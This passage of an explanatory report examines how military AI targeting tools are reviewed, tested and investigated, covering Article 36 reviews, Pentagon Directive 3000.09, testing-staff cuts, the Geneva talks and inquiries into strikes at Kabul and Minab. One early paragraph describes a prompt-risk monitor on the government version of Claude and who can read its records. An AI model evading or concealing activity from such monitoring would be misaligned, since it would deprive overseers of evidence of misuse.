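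The customer can also usually turn to another supplier. Palantir took over after Google left Project Maven, and OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. One company's refusal can delay a use or make it more expensive, but it prevents the use only if every capable supplier refuses or if the customer cannot build the tool itself. Refusing is also easier for a rich company. Anthropic told the court that the government's measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue, yet in November it sold shares at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. A small drone-software company whose main customer is the Pentagon could hardly take that risk.

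The Pentagon may already hold better evidence of misuse than any supplier could collect. The government version of Claude has a monitor that records a risk score for each prompt. The monitor cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. An inspector with the right clearance could look for prompts about Americans or unsupervised weapons, if the Pentagon keeps the records and lets the inspector read them.

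## What checks come before a system is fielded or a target is approved?

A government that won't let suppliers limit how it uses AI has to rely on its own checks. Officials carry out some before a system enters service and others on each target. Most of the checks on systems are meant for weapons, so it is often unclear whether software that only recommends targets has to pass them.

### Weapons review

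Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a state that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers normally ask whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes needless suffering, and whether soldiers can aim it at a military target and limit its effects. They judge the weapon by its expected use, so a rifle passes even though a soldier could use it to murder someone.

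The duty binds the more than 170 parties to the protocol, including Britain, Russia and Ukraine. The United States and Israel are not parties, though the Pentagon has required legal reviews of new weapons under its own rules since 1974. Few states seem to review new weapons. Counts up to the early 2020s found only about 20 with a known review procedure. The true number may be higher, because the protocol does not require states to publish their reviews or even to disclose that they conduct them.

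AI makes it harder to say whether soldiers can aim a weapon properly, because a model's accuracy can depend on where they use it. A missile is about as accurate in one country as in another, but the model in the earlier example produced a list that was about 95 percent right at a training camp and only 15 percent right in the general population. A lawyer could reasonably approve that model for the camp and reject it for a city, so an approval means little unless it states where and for what purpose the army may use the model.

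Software that only recommends targets is even harder to classify. It injures nobody by itself, so one can argue that it is no more a weapon than a map is. But a program that determines which 1,000 buildings a staff will consider changes how an army fights far more than a new bomb fuse does, and it could count as a "method of warfare." The protocol doesn't define that term, which leaves each state to decide.

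Small updates can also add up to a large change without any one of them looking like a new weapon. If a supplier updates a model every month and each update raises its false alarm rate by a tenth, the rate more than triples in a year.

An army can also approve every part of a system without reviewing how the parts work together. An army with five sensors, four recognition models and six weapons has 15 parts to examine but 120 ways to combine one of each. Lawyers could limit the work to the combinations that commanders plan to use. Reviewing the parts alone would have missed the problem at Minab, because the Tomahawk has been in service since the 1980s and nothing suggests that the missiles hit somewhere other than their aim points.

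CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, published in July 2026, proposes treating the linked kill chain as a weapon system in its own right. This would require changing the American definition of a lethal autonomous weapon and the regulations that depend on it. The proposal is meant as much to help field such systems as to restrain them, but it would let reviewers examine the whole chain.

### What triggers senior approval in the United States

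The Pentagon adds a policy check to the legal one. Its Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires three senior officials to approve certain autonomous weapons before formal development and three before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary for research at the first and the under secretary for acquisition at the second.

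The people who approve a weapon for fielding must first verify that testers have tried it under realistic conditions, that lawyers have finished their review and that trained operators can understand the controls. They must also confirm that someone will monitor changes in the weapon's surroundings, its data inputs and its use.

Whether a weapon needs this approval depends mainly on who selects the target. An operator who picks out a particular formation of enemy tanks has selected a target. Telling a drone to attack any tank of a certain model does not qualify, because a type of equipment is not a specific target under the directive.

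| System | Senior approval under the 2023 text? |
|---|---|
| Drone that continues to a truck its operator marked | No, because a person selected the target |
| Drone that searches an area for any tank of one model and attacks it | Yes |
| Supervised missile defense of a ship or base with people on it | No, exempt |
| Supervised defense of an uncrewed vehicle against enemy equipment | No, exempt |
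| Platform that ranks targets for people to approve and is not part of a weapon | No, outside the directive |

Breaking Defense noted that the exemption for uncrewed vehicles was new in the 2023 revision. The older exemption, for defending ships and bases, covers attacks that are too fast or too numerous for a person to approve each shot. The Patriot missile system appears to qualify, although it shot down two friendly jets in 2003. Exempt weapons still need testing and legal review. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior approvals for urgent military need.

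The last row of the table matters most for the strikes discussed so far. The directive covers finding possible targets, pointing them out to an operator and ranking them when these functions are part of a weapon, but it may not cover them when they run on a separate platform that sends coordinates to the weapon. The Pentagon could interpret "weapon system" to include such a platform, since its own dictionary counts related equipment and services, but there is no public sign that it has done so for Maven. Coverage might have helped, because the directive calls for data sources that the relevant staff can audit, and an audit of the target database might have found entries that nobody had checked for years.

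The directive is more precise than Article 36 about when an updated weapon needs another review. Officials must approve a weapon again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from what they approved. They are supposed to compare it with the approved version rather than the most recent one, so small changes should eventually add up to a new review. But officials have a lot of room to decide which differences are substantial.

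Little is known about how they have used that leeway. Human Rights Watch (2023) reported that, as of 2019, no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review, and that an official asked about it in January 2023 declined to discuss individual weapons. The Pentagon has stayed largely silent since, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Congress should know more, because laws listed in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) require the Pentagon to report to the defense committees each year on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and to notify Congress of any waiver or change to the directive.

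On June 5, 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered that the directive be updated within 90 days (by September 3) and reviewed every year after that. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, asked Hegseth in a letter a week later how he would manage the risks if a faster process shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes the update as an opportunity, because people routinely confuse the directive's categories with one another and with newer terms such as "agentic warfare". It is unclear whether the Pentagon had issued the update by early December, and the latest version that appears to be public is from January 2023.

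In November 2024, the British Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, a policy that sets rules for AI across the armed forces, not only in weapons. Project teams must assess ethical risks throughout a system's life, and senior officers must answer for those risks. A British equivalent of Maven would therefore need an assessment even if it were not classed as a weapon. That assessment would not necessarily be strict, though, and there is little public evidence of how the ministry applies the policy to targeting software.

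American policy is moving toward faster approval. In October 2026, the Pentagon issued a memo on counter-drone weapons, and The St. Kitts Nevis Observer published the announcement as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. Under the memo, lawyers should generally finish their reviews within 10 days of receiving the information they need. The services may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates a new risk. An official who refuses a request must send a written explanation to the task force in charge of counter-drone work, but the announcement describes no such duty for an official who approves one. Hegseth issued a corrected copy of the memo in November (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

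Officials have good reasons to hurry with a jammer that protects a base from drones, and repeating an identical test wastes time. But the memo also tells them to use earlier test data to speed up "comparable decisions", and with AI it can be hard to know which situations are comparable.

### Why a good test result may not carry over

A model's test score depends on the mix of conditions in the test. Suppose a recognition model is right 95 percent of the time in clear air and 60 percent of the time in dust. If a tenth of the test images are dusty, its overall score is 91.5 percent. In a place where half the images are dusty, the same model's accuracy drops to 77.5 percent. Snow can also lower the accuracy of a model trained on summer images, and so can a new camera with lower resolution. Testers can partly solve this by reporting a separate score for each condition, but only for conditions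 they thought to include.

The number of trials also matters. A model that is wrong 1 percent of the time would get through 300 trials without a mistake about once in 20 attempts, so a perfect score on 300 trials cannot rule out an error rate that high. If software with that error rate chose the aim points for the 13,500 American strikes in the Iran war, it would get about 135 wrong.

Testers therefore need varied conditions, many trials and some independence from the people who want the system in service. In the United States, much of that independence comes from the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation. The services run most of the tests, while the office approves the test plans for major programs and judges whether the results are convincing. In May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office to cut its civilian staff and drop functions that the law did not require or that duplicated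 other work.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the results a year later. The staffing figures in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) add up to 89 authorized civilian positions in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 the following January. A letter from Senator Warren's office (2026) cites GAO for a larger drop, from 126 to 30. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) also reports a loss of nearly 100 posts, so the 89 may leave out some positions. The office lost about two-thirds or three-quarters of its civilian posts within weeks, depending on the count. The land warfare team fell from 19 to four and was back up to only five by January.

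The number of programs the office oversees also fell, from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in 2025, which GAO attributes to several causes. Using the smaller staffing count, the office had about three programs per civilian post before the cuts and nearly six at the low point.

The staff the office lost included senior civilians who, according to GAO, had given it a more equal standing with the military leaders of weapons programs. GAO also found that stopping a support contract disrupted access to test data for about two months, and that losing secure workspace made it harder to oversee classified programs. This is a particular problem for targeting software, much of which runs on classified networks.

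Fast-track programs receive the least oversight. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 programs on one fast-track path, although it had received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to expand this work. Staff worried that the military services might choose the path to avoid certain tests.

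GAO warns that troops could receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls". With fewer independent testers, it will take longer to find out whether they have. None of this shows that a faulty weapon has reached troops because of the cuts. The services still test weapons, and some of the office's work may have been duplication.

A second GAO review, published on October 14, 2026, focused on AI. Auditors surveyed officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including some that identify targets automatically. Six officials had identified risks in using the systems in operations, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the systems after deployment. Four said their projects' requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

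Ten projects are too few to represent 300, and some of the ten were at an early stage. But the Pentagon's Responsible AI Division, which could help them, had filled only three of its 10 positions, and GAO thought it unlikely to fill the rest. Without monitoring after deployment, nobody will notice that a model's operating conditions have changed, for example from clear air to dust.

### Checks on each target

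Once a system is in service, the remaining checks apply to each target. Analysts vet the intelligence, lawyers advise, and staff check the site against a list of protected places. In some American commands, specialists in civilian harm have also reviewed targets.

Some of these checks are optional in practice. Before the attack on Iran, commanders reportedly could and did approve targets despite warnings that the records needed rechecking. Commanders have the strongest reason to skip an optional check when a large attack is due within days, which is also when outdated records are most likely to get through.

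Under Additional Protocol I, states must make legal advisers available to commanders. The adviser usually works from the target file, and the commander makes the decision. If the file describes a naval facility, the adviser can correctly conclude that the law allows an attack on one. It may be more useful for the adviser to ask when the latest image was taken, because the site may have changed since then.

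A no-strike list contains places that forces may not attack, such as hospitals, schools, embassies and religious sites. Software can check a target against the list quickly and well, because comparing coordinates takes almost no judgment. The check fails when a site is missing from the list or when the attacking crew doesn't have it. On October 3, 2015, an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The US military's investigation found that the hospital was on the no-strike list, but the crew had taken off early to support troops on the ground and did not have the list aboard. Linking systems could prevent the second failure by sending every aircraft the current list, but it would not have protected a school that analysts still classified as a naval facility, because they had little reason to list it.

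Civilian harm mitigation teams look for that sort of omission. They map the civilian surroundings of a target, estimate who is likely to be there and when, and suggest less dangerous ways to attack. For example, a team might notice that a compound has a separate entrance for children and propose striking at night. The Biden administration built up the teams after an American drone strike killed 10 civilians in Kabul in August 2021, and their reviews became routine but were never mandatory.

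Hegseth then dismantled most of them. People with direct knowledge told the Los Angeles Times that he cut staff across a number of teams by roughly 90 percent, to fewer than 20 people. Central Command's team went from ten people to one. If checking one site takes an hour, ten people working ten-hour days can check 1,000 targets in ten days, while one person needs 100. Nobody on the team looked at the Minab site, partly because of the staff cuts and partly because officials had decided not to involve the team in planning. Those who spoke about the inquiry could not say whether a review would have raised doubts about the school, but it would have started from a map of civilian life around the target, which the military's database evidently did not contain.

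The department does not appear to have publicly explained these particular cuts. Hegseth has argued more generally that restrictive rules of engagement hold troops back, and told senior officers in September 2025 that he wanted to end them. A defender of the cuts could add that commanders, lawyers and targeting staff already have a legal duty to protect civilians, so a separate team duplicates their work and slows it down. That argument is weakened by the pace of the first day against Iran, which evidently left them no time to do the team's job.

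The Pentagon's written doctrine has meanwhile moved in the other direction on civilian harm. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revised targeting guide with new material on mitigating such harm, which a Joint Staff spokesperson called one of the key updates. The guide also describes possible future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to a Bloomberg report carried in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A person initiates the action in current practice, as the guide describes it. The guide warns that relying on AI alone poses serious moral and legal dilemmas, and it calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not provide them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The guide is unclassified but unpublished, and the latest public edition dates from 2018,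 so outsiders cannot check which target reviews are now compulsory.

### What governments agreed in Geneva

International rules could make some of these checks binding on every state that accepts them. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. In September 2026, 128 states agreed by consensus on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons, according to news.at's *UN-Konferenz in Genf entscheidet bis Freitag, wie es bei Killerrobotern weitergeht*. A review conference in Geneva then had to decide what to do with the text.

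The conference ended early on November 21 with an agreement to spend two years drawing up an international instrument. Because some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", the mandate is to "develop" the instrument, which may or may not be legally binding. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that most countries wanted binding rules, while the United States and Russia opposed them.

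Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but acknowledged its limits and said a binding treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity and pointed out that 163 states had called for negotiations the month before, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Both assessments are fair. Governments have agreed to draft something after more than a decade of talks, but the convention works by consensus, which lets a few states hold up the rest. Human Rights Watch had complained before the conference, in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), that some states were using the rule that way.

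American officials have long argued that existing law covers autonomous weapons and that automation may spare civilians. In a 2018 paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, they wrote that automated identification and tracking can let weapons hit military targets more accurately. The Stop Killer Robots coalition wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people or that people cannot meaningfully control.

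Even a strict treaty might not cover the software involved in the best-known strikes. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) gives the usual definition of a lethal autonomous weapon, which excludes Maven, Gospel and Lavender because a person approves each attack. If the final text keeps that definition, the new rules would cover a drone that finds and attacks a target on its own, but not the same drone if it waited for an operator to tap a screen, whether the operator had studied the target for an hour or only glanced at it.

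Drafters have a practical reason to leave decision-support systems out of new rules on autonomous weapons. A rule covering all software that helps choose targets might also cover digital maps, weather forecasts and spreadsheets. It would also make consensus harder to reach among states that could not agree on the word "negotiate". A narrower rule could cover only software that nominates or ranks people and places for attack, but the mandate agreed in Geneva is for an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. Until governments take up decision support separately, it is governed only by the law that applies to the people who approve the strikes.

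## What happens after a strike goes wrong?

When the earlier checks fail, the force that carried out the strike usually investigates it. The 1949 Geneva Conventions oblige states to search for people suspected of the gravest violations, such as deliberately killing civilians, and to try them or hand them over to a state that will. The International Committee of the Red Cross holds that states must investigate every suspected war crime. But a civilian death alone doesn't trigger this duty, because the attack may have been lawful. Someone still has to look into the deaths to determine whether there are grounds for suspicion, and armies have a lot of discretion over how thoroughly they do so.

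Human rights law can also require a state to investigate deaths from a strike, though the state can meet that duty without punishing anyone. In 2009 a German colonel ordered an airstrike on two fuel tankers near Kunduz, Afghanistan, and it killed many civilians. German prosecutors closed the case without charges because they concluded that the colonel had believed only Taliban fighters were at the site. In *Hanan v. Germany* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights held that Germany had to investigate the deaths and had done so adequately.

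### Where cases drop out

The names of the stages vary between countries, but the usual order is as follows.

| Stage | Main question | Common reasons a case stops |
|---|---|---|
| Initial assessment | Did our strike probably harm civilians? | No matching strike in the records, or no civilians visible on the video |
| Administrative inquiry | What happened, and why? | The investigator finds a mistake but no misconduct |
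| Criminal inquiry | Did someone commit a crime? | Too little evidence of intent or recklessness |
| Payment or apology | What do we offer the family? | The military never accepted the death, or chooses not to pay |

Most cases end at the first stage, the military's own assessment of the report. In December 2021 The New York Times published an analysis of 1,311 American assessments of reported civilian harm in the air war against Islamic State. The military had judged 216 of the reports credible, or about one in six. Its assessors had visited the site in one case and interviewed witnesses or survivors in two. None of the records included a finding of wrongdoing or disciplinary action, and the military had made fewer than a dozen condolence payments.

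A sound review process may still accept few reports of civilian deaths, because some reports are false, describe a strike already reported or concern another country's aircraft. But these reasons seem unlikely to explain the whole gap between official and outside counts. The American-led coalition accepted responsibility for about 1,400 civilian deaths in Iraq and Syria, less than a fifth of Airwars's lowest estimate of about 8,000. Britain, which dropped thousands of bombs and missiles in the same campaign, has acknowledged one civilian death.

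Airwars relies heavily on local reports, and witnesses in a city like Mosul could not always tell a coalition bomb from Iraqi artillery, so its count may include some deaths that others caused. The official count may miss deaths, because assessors who rely on video from above rarely see people who were indoors, and a death may never be recorded if the family does not know how to contact the military.

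### The Kabul strike of August 2021

On August 29, 2021, three days after a suicide bomber killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at Kabul airport, American forces were watching for a second attack. Intelligence suggested that the attackers might use a white Toyota Corolla, one of the most common cars in the city. Drones spent about eight hours following one driven by Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid group.

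Ahmadi stopped at a house the watchers associated with Islamic State, drove colleagues around and loaded containers into the car. The watchers mistook the containers for explosives. When he pulled into the courtyard of his home, a drone fired a Hellfire missile that killed him and nine members of his family, seven of them children. None of his movements was strong evidence of a bomb plot, but once the watchers suspected one, each stop seemed to fit it. No public account attributes the mistake to AI.

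Central Command said that day that it had no indication of civilian casualties, and that large secondary explosions showed the car had contained explosives. When reports spread that children had died, it said it was assessing those reports. On September 1 General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called the strike "righteous".

The New York Times published its own investigation on September 10. Its reporters obtained security-camera footage from the aid group's office that showed Ahmadi and a colleague filling containers with water. At the house, they found no blown-out walls, which a second, larger explosion would have left. A week later, the head of Central Command called the strike a tragic mistake and said Ahmadi was unlikely to have had any link to Islamic State.

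Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, then reviewed the strike. He was outside the chain of command for it. In November he reported no violation of law and blamed communication failures and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new information as support for what one already believes. He also found that a child was visible on the video two minutes before launch, though he thought this was easy to miss in real time. In December the Pentagon announced that it would punish nobody.

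Documents that The New York Times obtained through a lawsuit in 2023 showed that military analysts had reported possible civilian casualties within minutes of the strike. Within about three hours, they had assessed that it had killed at least three children. This made the first denials look worse, because the military's own staff had suspected the truth more than a week before the newspaper proved it.

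The Pentagon offered the family condolence payments and help with moving to the United States. It also changed its procedures. In August 2022 Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin issued an action plan that created a center for civilian protection, added specialists to the commands, and called for people to challenge assumptions before a strike. A 2023 instruction set common rules for assessing reports of harm. Hegseth later cut the staff who were supposed to make these reforms work.

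### The Minab inquiry

Officials told the Los Angeles Times that some Pentagon staff knew within hours of the school strike on February 28, 2026, that the United States was responsible. The first news report of an internal finding of U.S. responsibility appeared on March 5, according to *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings* (Stewart and Ali, 2026). Central Command's Admiral Brad Cooper ordered a fuller investigation that month. A general from outside the command led it and submitted findings in April, according to CNN reporting summarized in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*.

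It is unclear what has held up the report since then. Cooper told a House committee on May 19 that the investigation was "coming to the end". He called it unusually complex because the school was on an active Iranian cruise missile base. But *US probe into strike on Iran girls' school near conclusion* (Stewart and Zengerle, 2026) notes that archived copies of the school's website show it was next to the compound. The base might make it harder to establish why planners chose the site, but it should not make it much harder to establish whose missile hit it. At the same hearing, Adam Smith, the committee's top Democrat, said that the Pentagon used to accept initial responsibility for errant strikes before finishing its investigations.

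President Trump suggested that the missile might have been Iran's, then told reporters in June that "nobody did that on purpose" and that he could have a report for them the next day, according to Federal Times' *Senate eyes Hegseth travel cuts without probes into Iran school bombing* (2026). In July he told Fox News that he didn't think anybody would ever be able to say what happened.

The military also postponed a review it normally carries out soon after such a strike. Damage assessment has three phases. Within a week, staff finished the first two, which cover whether the missiles hit and damaged the intended target. As of early July, nobody had ordered the third phase, in which analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency, go through all the available intelligence. One of CNN's sources said the review could not run alongside the independent investigation. Another said the Pentagon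 wanted to avoid a repeat of June 2025. The agency's assessment that month of strikes on Iranian nuclear sites undercut Trump's claim that they had "obliterated" Iran's program, and the agency's director later lost his job.

The first explanation is plausible for March but less so for July, three months after the outside general had submitted the findings. An official said the causes needed further study because the mistakes went back years, but that seems a good reason to bring in intelligence analysts rather than keep them waiting. Central Command had also given only a few officers access to the interviews with people involved in the strike, so commanders who were still attacking Iran could not use them to avoid the same mistake.

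In October, officials said the report had been nearly complete for months. Advisers to Hegseth had told some Pentagon staff they intended to hold it until after the November 3 elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, though no one had made a final decision on timing. Officially, the Pentagon said the investigation was ongoing. As of December 5, the report did not appear to have been released.

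### Two draft laws to force its release

In a July letter, 25 senators asked the Pentagon for the full report, a public version and a plan to prevent another such strike, all by July 20 (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, *Schiff Joins Slotkin, Gillibrand, & Colleagues to Press Pentagon to Release Findings*, 2026). The deadline passed without a release. The annual defense bill gives Congress stronger tools, and both chambers included provisions about Minab in their drafts.

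The House provision came from Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat. Its text, on the legislation site Bill Sponsor, would give the Pentagon 30 days after the investigation is complete to report the results. This deadline is weak because the Pentagon decides when an investigation is complete. Another Democrat, García (2026), proposed in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-33* that the 30 days start when the bill became law. News reports in October still described the original wording, so the House presumably did not adopt García's amendment.

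The Senate committee sought to block Hegseth's travel funds until the Pentagon releases a report (AP, *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report*, 2026). Senators from both parties supported the provision, which also covers three strikes in Yemen in April 2025.

| | House bill | García's alternative | Senate committee's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the report is due | 30 days after the inquiry is complete | 30 days after the bill becomes law | No date, but Hegseth's office can spend only 25% of its travel funds until then |
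| What Congress gets | A report on the results | All records | The unredacted investigation and supporting documents |
| What the public gets | The unclassified part | Redacted reports, the source of the data behind the strike, and any discipline | Nothing is specified |

A thin summary would be less likely to satisfy the Senate's version, but the House's would do more for the public. A final law could include both, but none had been enacted by December 5. Senate Democrats blocked the bill in July over the Iran war, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections* (2026). Staff from the two chambers began merging the drafts in September, and The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) expected no vote before December. Senators were still asking for changes to other parts of the bill when Hegseth addressed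 a defense forum on December 5, according to Yeni Safak's *Hegseth urges Congress to approve $1.5 trillion defense budget*. Democrats will control both chambers from January and have promised intense oversight of the Pentagon, so lawmakers are likely to keep demanding the report whatever happens to the bill.

### Port Shuaiba, an inquiry that wasn't looking for fault

The day after the Minab strike, an Iranian drone hit an American command post at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait and killed six soldiers. The Army's investigation ended in June, but the families did not hear the findings until mid-November. Reporters obtained the report in early December. It is nearly 400 pages long, and more than 50 of those pages are completely blank.

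The Army's report on the Iranian drone strike in Kuwait concludes that "every effort was made" to prevent deaths, but some of the sworn statements in it conflict with that conclusion, according to The Straits Times' *Army made 'every effort' to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026). Soldiers told investigators about shortcomings and worries about the port's security. A loudspeaker announced an "all clear" at about 9:38 a.m., and the troops took off their protective gear. About 20 minutes later, the drone, which radar had not detected, came through the roof. CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike* reports that soldiers also said they had seen prewar intelligence that put the site on an Iranian target list.

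The investigators did not recommend disciplining anyone. But a US official told the Associated Press, in a story carried by WSOC-TV, that their task was to establish the facts and that looking for wrongdoing would have required a different approach. The official said the Army would have reconsidered if they had come across malfeasance. That provides some protection, but investigators who are not looking for misconduct are less likely to ask who received a warning and why that person ignored it. The lack of recommended punishment is therefore weak evidence of whether anyone deserved it.

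The Army had reasons to separate the two tasks. Witnesses may talk more freely when they are not facing charges, and the facts can help other bases before a slower legal case ends. But the report offers those bases little advice. Major Stephen Ramsbottom, who was wounded in the attack and has filed a whistleblower complaint with Congress, wants an outside investigation. The families of these soldiers still got far more than the families in Minab, including a private briefing that one relative said lasted about three hours.

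### Israel's fact-finding mechanism

In 2014 Israel set up a standing body to examine such incidents, the General Staff's Fact-Finding Assessment Mechanism. Officers from outside the unit involved collect the facts and pass them to the Military Advocate General, the army's chief lawyer, who decides whether to open a criminal investigation. But the Military Advocate General also oversees the lawyers who advise on attacks, and so may have to judge a strike that those lawyers approved.

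A military can review a mistaken strike quickly. On April 1, 2024, Israeli drones hit three cars from the charity World Central Kitchen, one after another, killing seven aid workers. Within four days the army published findings that its forces had wrongly believed the cars were carrying Hamas gunmen. It dismissed two officers and reprimanded three commanders. Most of the dead were foreigners from allied countries, whose governments demanded answers.

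Action on Armed Violence, a British research group, found 52 cases between October 2023 and June 2025 in which the Israeli military said it was investigating or would investigate alleged harm or wrongdoing. The cases involved the deaths of 1,303 Palestinians. Thirty-nine had no reported outcome, and the military had closed another seven without finding fault. Only one case led to a prison sentence, for abusing detainees rather than for a strike. The group relied on English-language news, so it may have missed some results, and inquiries are slow while fighting continues. Still, cases with no reported outcome offer little to victims' relatives or to anyone trying to learn how often a targeting system goes wrong.

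### What can investigators learn about the software?

Machine records can correct human memory. After the cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, crew members sincerely recalled that the plane had been descending toward the ship, but data tapes from the ship's combat system showed that it had been climbing.

It is much less clear whether such records exist for AI-assisted strikes, since the US military could not tell whether it had used AI at al-Qaim. Public accounts of the Minab inquiry mention interviews, satellite images and the analyst's remark from 2019, but not a recording of what the staff saw in Maven. Such a recording could show whether the software displayed any warning about the school's entry. Opening the entry now would not settle this, because Palantir has since changed Maven, and today's version might flag a problem that was not visible on February 28. If someone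 has corrected the database, the entry would also now list the site as a school.

Language models make reconstruction even harder, because the same model can give different answers to the same question. To check whether a model's summary left out a doubt, an investigator needs the summary itself, not just the name of the model that wrote it. After the Kabul strike, the inspector general could find the child by watching the drone video again, because that recording had survived.

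The House's draft defense bill would start to fill this gap. It includes a program to report, track and analyze AI incidents across the Pentagon, according to *Rep. Sara Jacobs Votes Against NDAA Due to Lack of Constraints* (2026), published by her office. The program's coverage would depend on how it defines an incident. If it recorded only malfunctions, it could miss the Minab strike, where the software may have worked exactly as designed.

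### The case for investigating from inside

Armies have good reasons to investigate their own strikes. Outsiders could not have watched the drone video from Kabul or found the 2019 remark about the school, which was in a classified tool. Military investigators know how a strike cell works, can order a witness to appear, and can read intelligence whose publication might get an informant killed. A commander may also need to fix a problem by the next day, long before an outside body has its security clearances. Critics who want outside inquiries generally want them in addition to the military's own.

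The people with the best access to information about a strike also have the most to lose from an investigation. Cooper ordered the Minab investigation, its findings went back to the command that had carried out the strike, and political appointees are now deciding when to release them to anyone else. Choosing a general from outside the command helps with the fact-finding but doesn't change who decides when to release the findings. Mark Esper, Trump's defense secretary in his first term, told Bloomberg that the military should acknowledge its mistakes and fix them.

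Internal investigators also tend to rely on the evidence their own forces collected, which may be what misled those forces. The Kabul drone video could be read in two ways, and the people watching it chose the wrong one. The official account changed because of footage from a non-military office camera and a visit to a courtyard the military had seen only from the air.

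## Who can be held responsible?

If the Pentagon releases its report on Minab, it will probably describe several people who could have stopped the strike, none of whom meant to hit a school. A Pentagon official told Lyngaas that responsibility for using an AI tool lawfully "rests with the human operator and the chain of command", not with the software. The operator and commanders are the obvious people to look at first, but convicting any of them would require proof of what they knew.

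### Intent, recklessness and negligence

Suppose an officer approves a missile strike on a building listed as a barracks, and it turns out to be a school.

| What the officer knew or did | Kind of fault | War crime? |
|---|---|---|
| Knew it was a school with no military use | Intent | Yes |
| Knew there was a serious chance it was a school, and took that chance without good reason | Recklessness | Courts and governments disagree |
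| Never thought about the risk, though a careful officer would have checked | Negligence | Usually not |
| Checked properly and found no sign of a school | None (a reasonable mistake) | No |

A reckless officer and a negligent one may both have failed to open the same photograph, but only the reckless officer was aware of the risk.

An honest and reasonable mistake is usually not a crime, because criminal courts look for a guilty mind as well as a harmful result. They also judge a decision on the information available at the time. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic of unlawfully laying waste to northern Norway. He had done it to slow a Soviet pursuit that never came, but the judges accepted that he had honestly thought it necessary. Even a careless mistake can defeat a charge that requires intent, since someone who believes a school is a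 barracks does not intend to attack a school.

Carelessness can break the law of war without being a war crime. Rona (2026), in *The Iranian School Strike*, gives the example of prisoners of war, who have a right to musical instruments under the Third Geneva Convention, although no court seems able to jail anyone for withholding them. Rona thinks the Minab strike almost certainly broke the rule on precautions. But the drafters of the Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court (ICC), left that rule out of their list of crimes because they thought it was too vague to enforce with criminal punishment.

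### Operators and commanders

The operator who launches a missile is easy to identify but hard to convict. According to Rona, people low in the chain of command are criminally liable only if they knew their orders were unlawful. They cannot plead superior orders if the order was manifestly unlawful, such as an order to shoot prisoners. An order to strike a building listed as a naval facility does not look unlawful.

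American military law is also poorly suited to these cases. The Uniform Code of Military Justice lists no specific war crimes, so a prosecutor would have to use a general offense such as murder or involuntary manslaughter. *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?* (Kumar, 2026) quotes a retired military lawyer, Brian Cox, who compares this to forcing a square peg through a round hole. Dereliction of duty is easier to prove because negligence is enough, but the penalties are much lighter. After its 2015 attack on the hospital in Kunduz, the US military found that some of its personnel had broken the law of armed conflict. It said the term "war crimes" was typically reserved for intentional acts. It gave 16 people administrative punishments and charged nobody.

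Commanders who order an attack face the same questions about what they knew. They can also be responsible for crimes their subordinates commit, if a prosecutor shows that they had effective control over the subordinates, knew or should have known about the crimes, and failed to prevent or punish them. "Should have known" is easier to prove than intent, but a subordinate must first have committed a crime. If everyone below the commander made an honest mistake, that requirement isn't met. The same difficulty arises with an autonomous weapon, because a machine cannot commit a crime.

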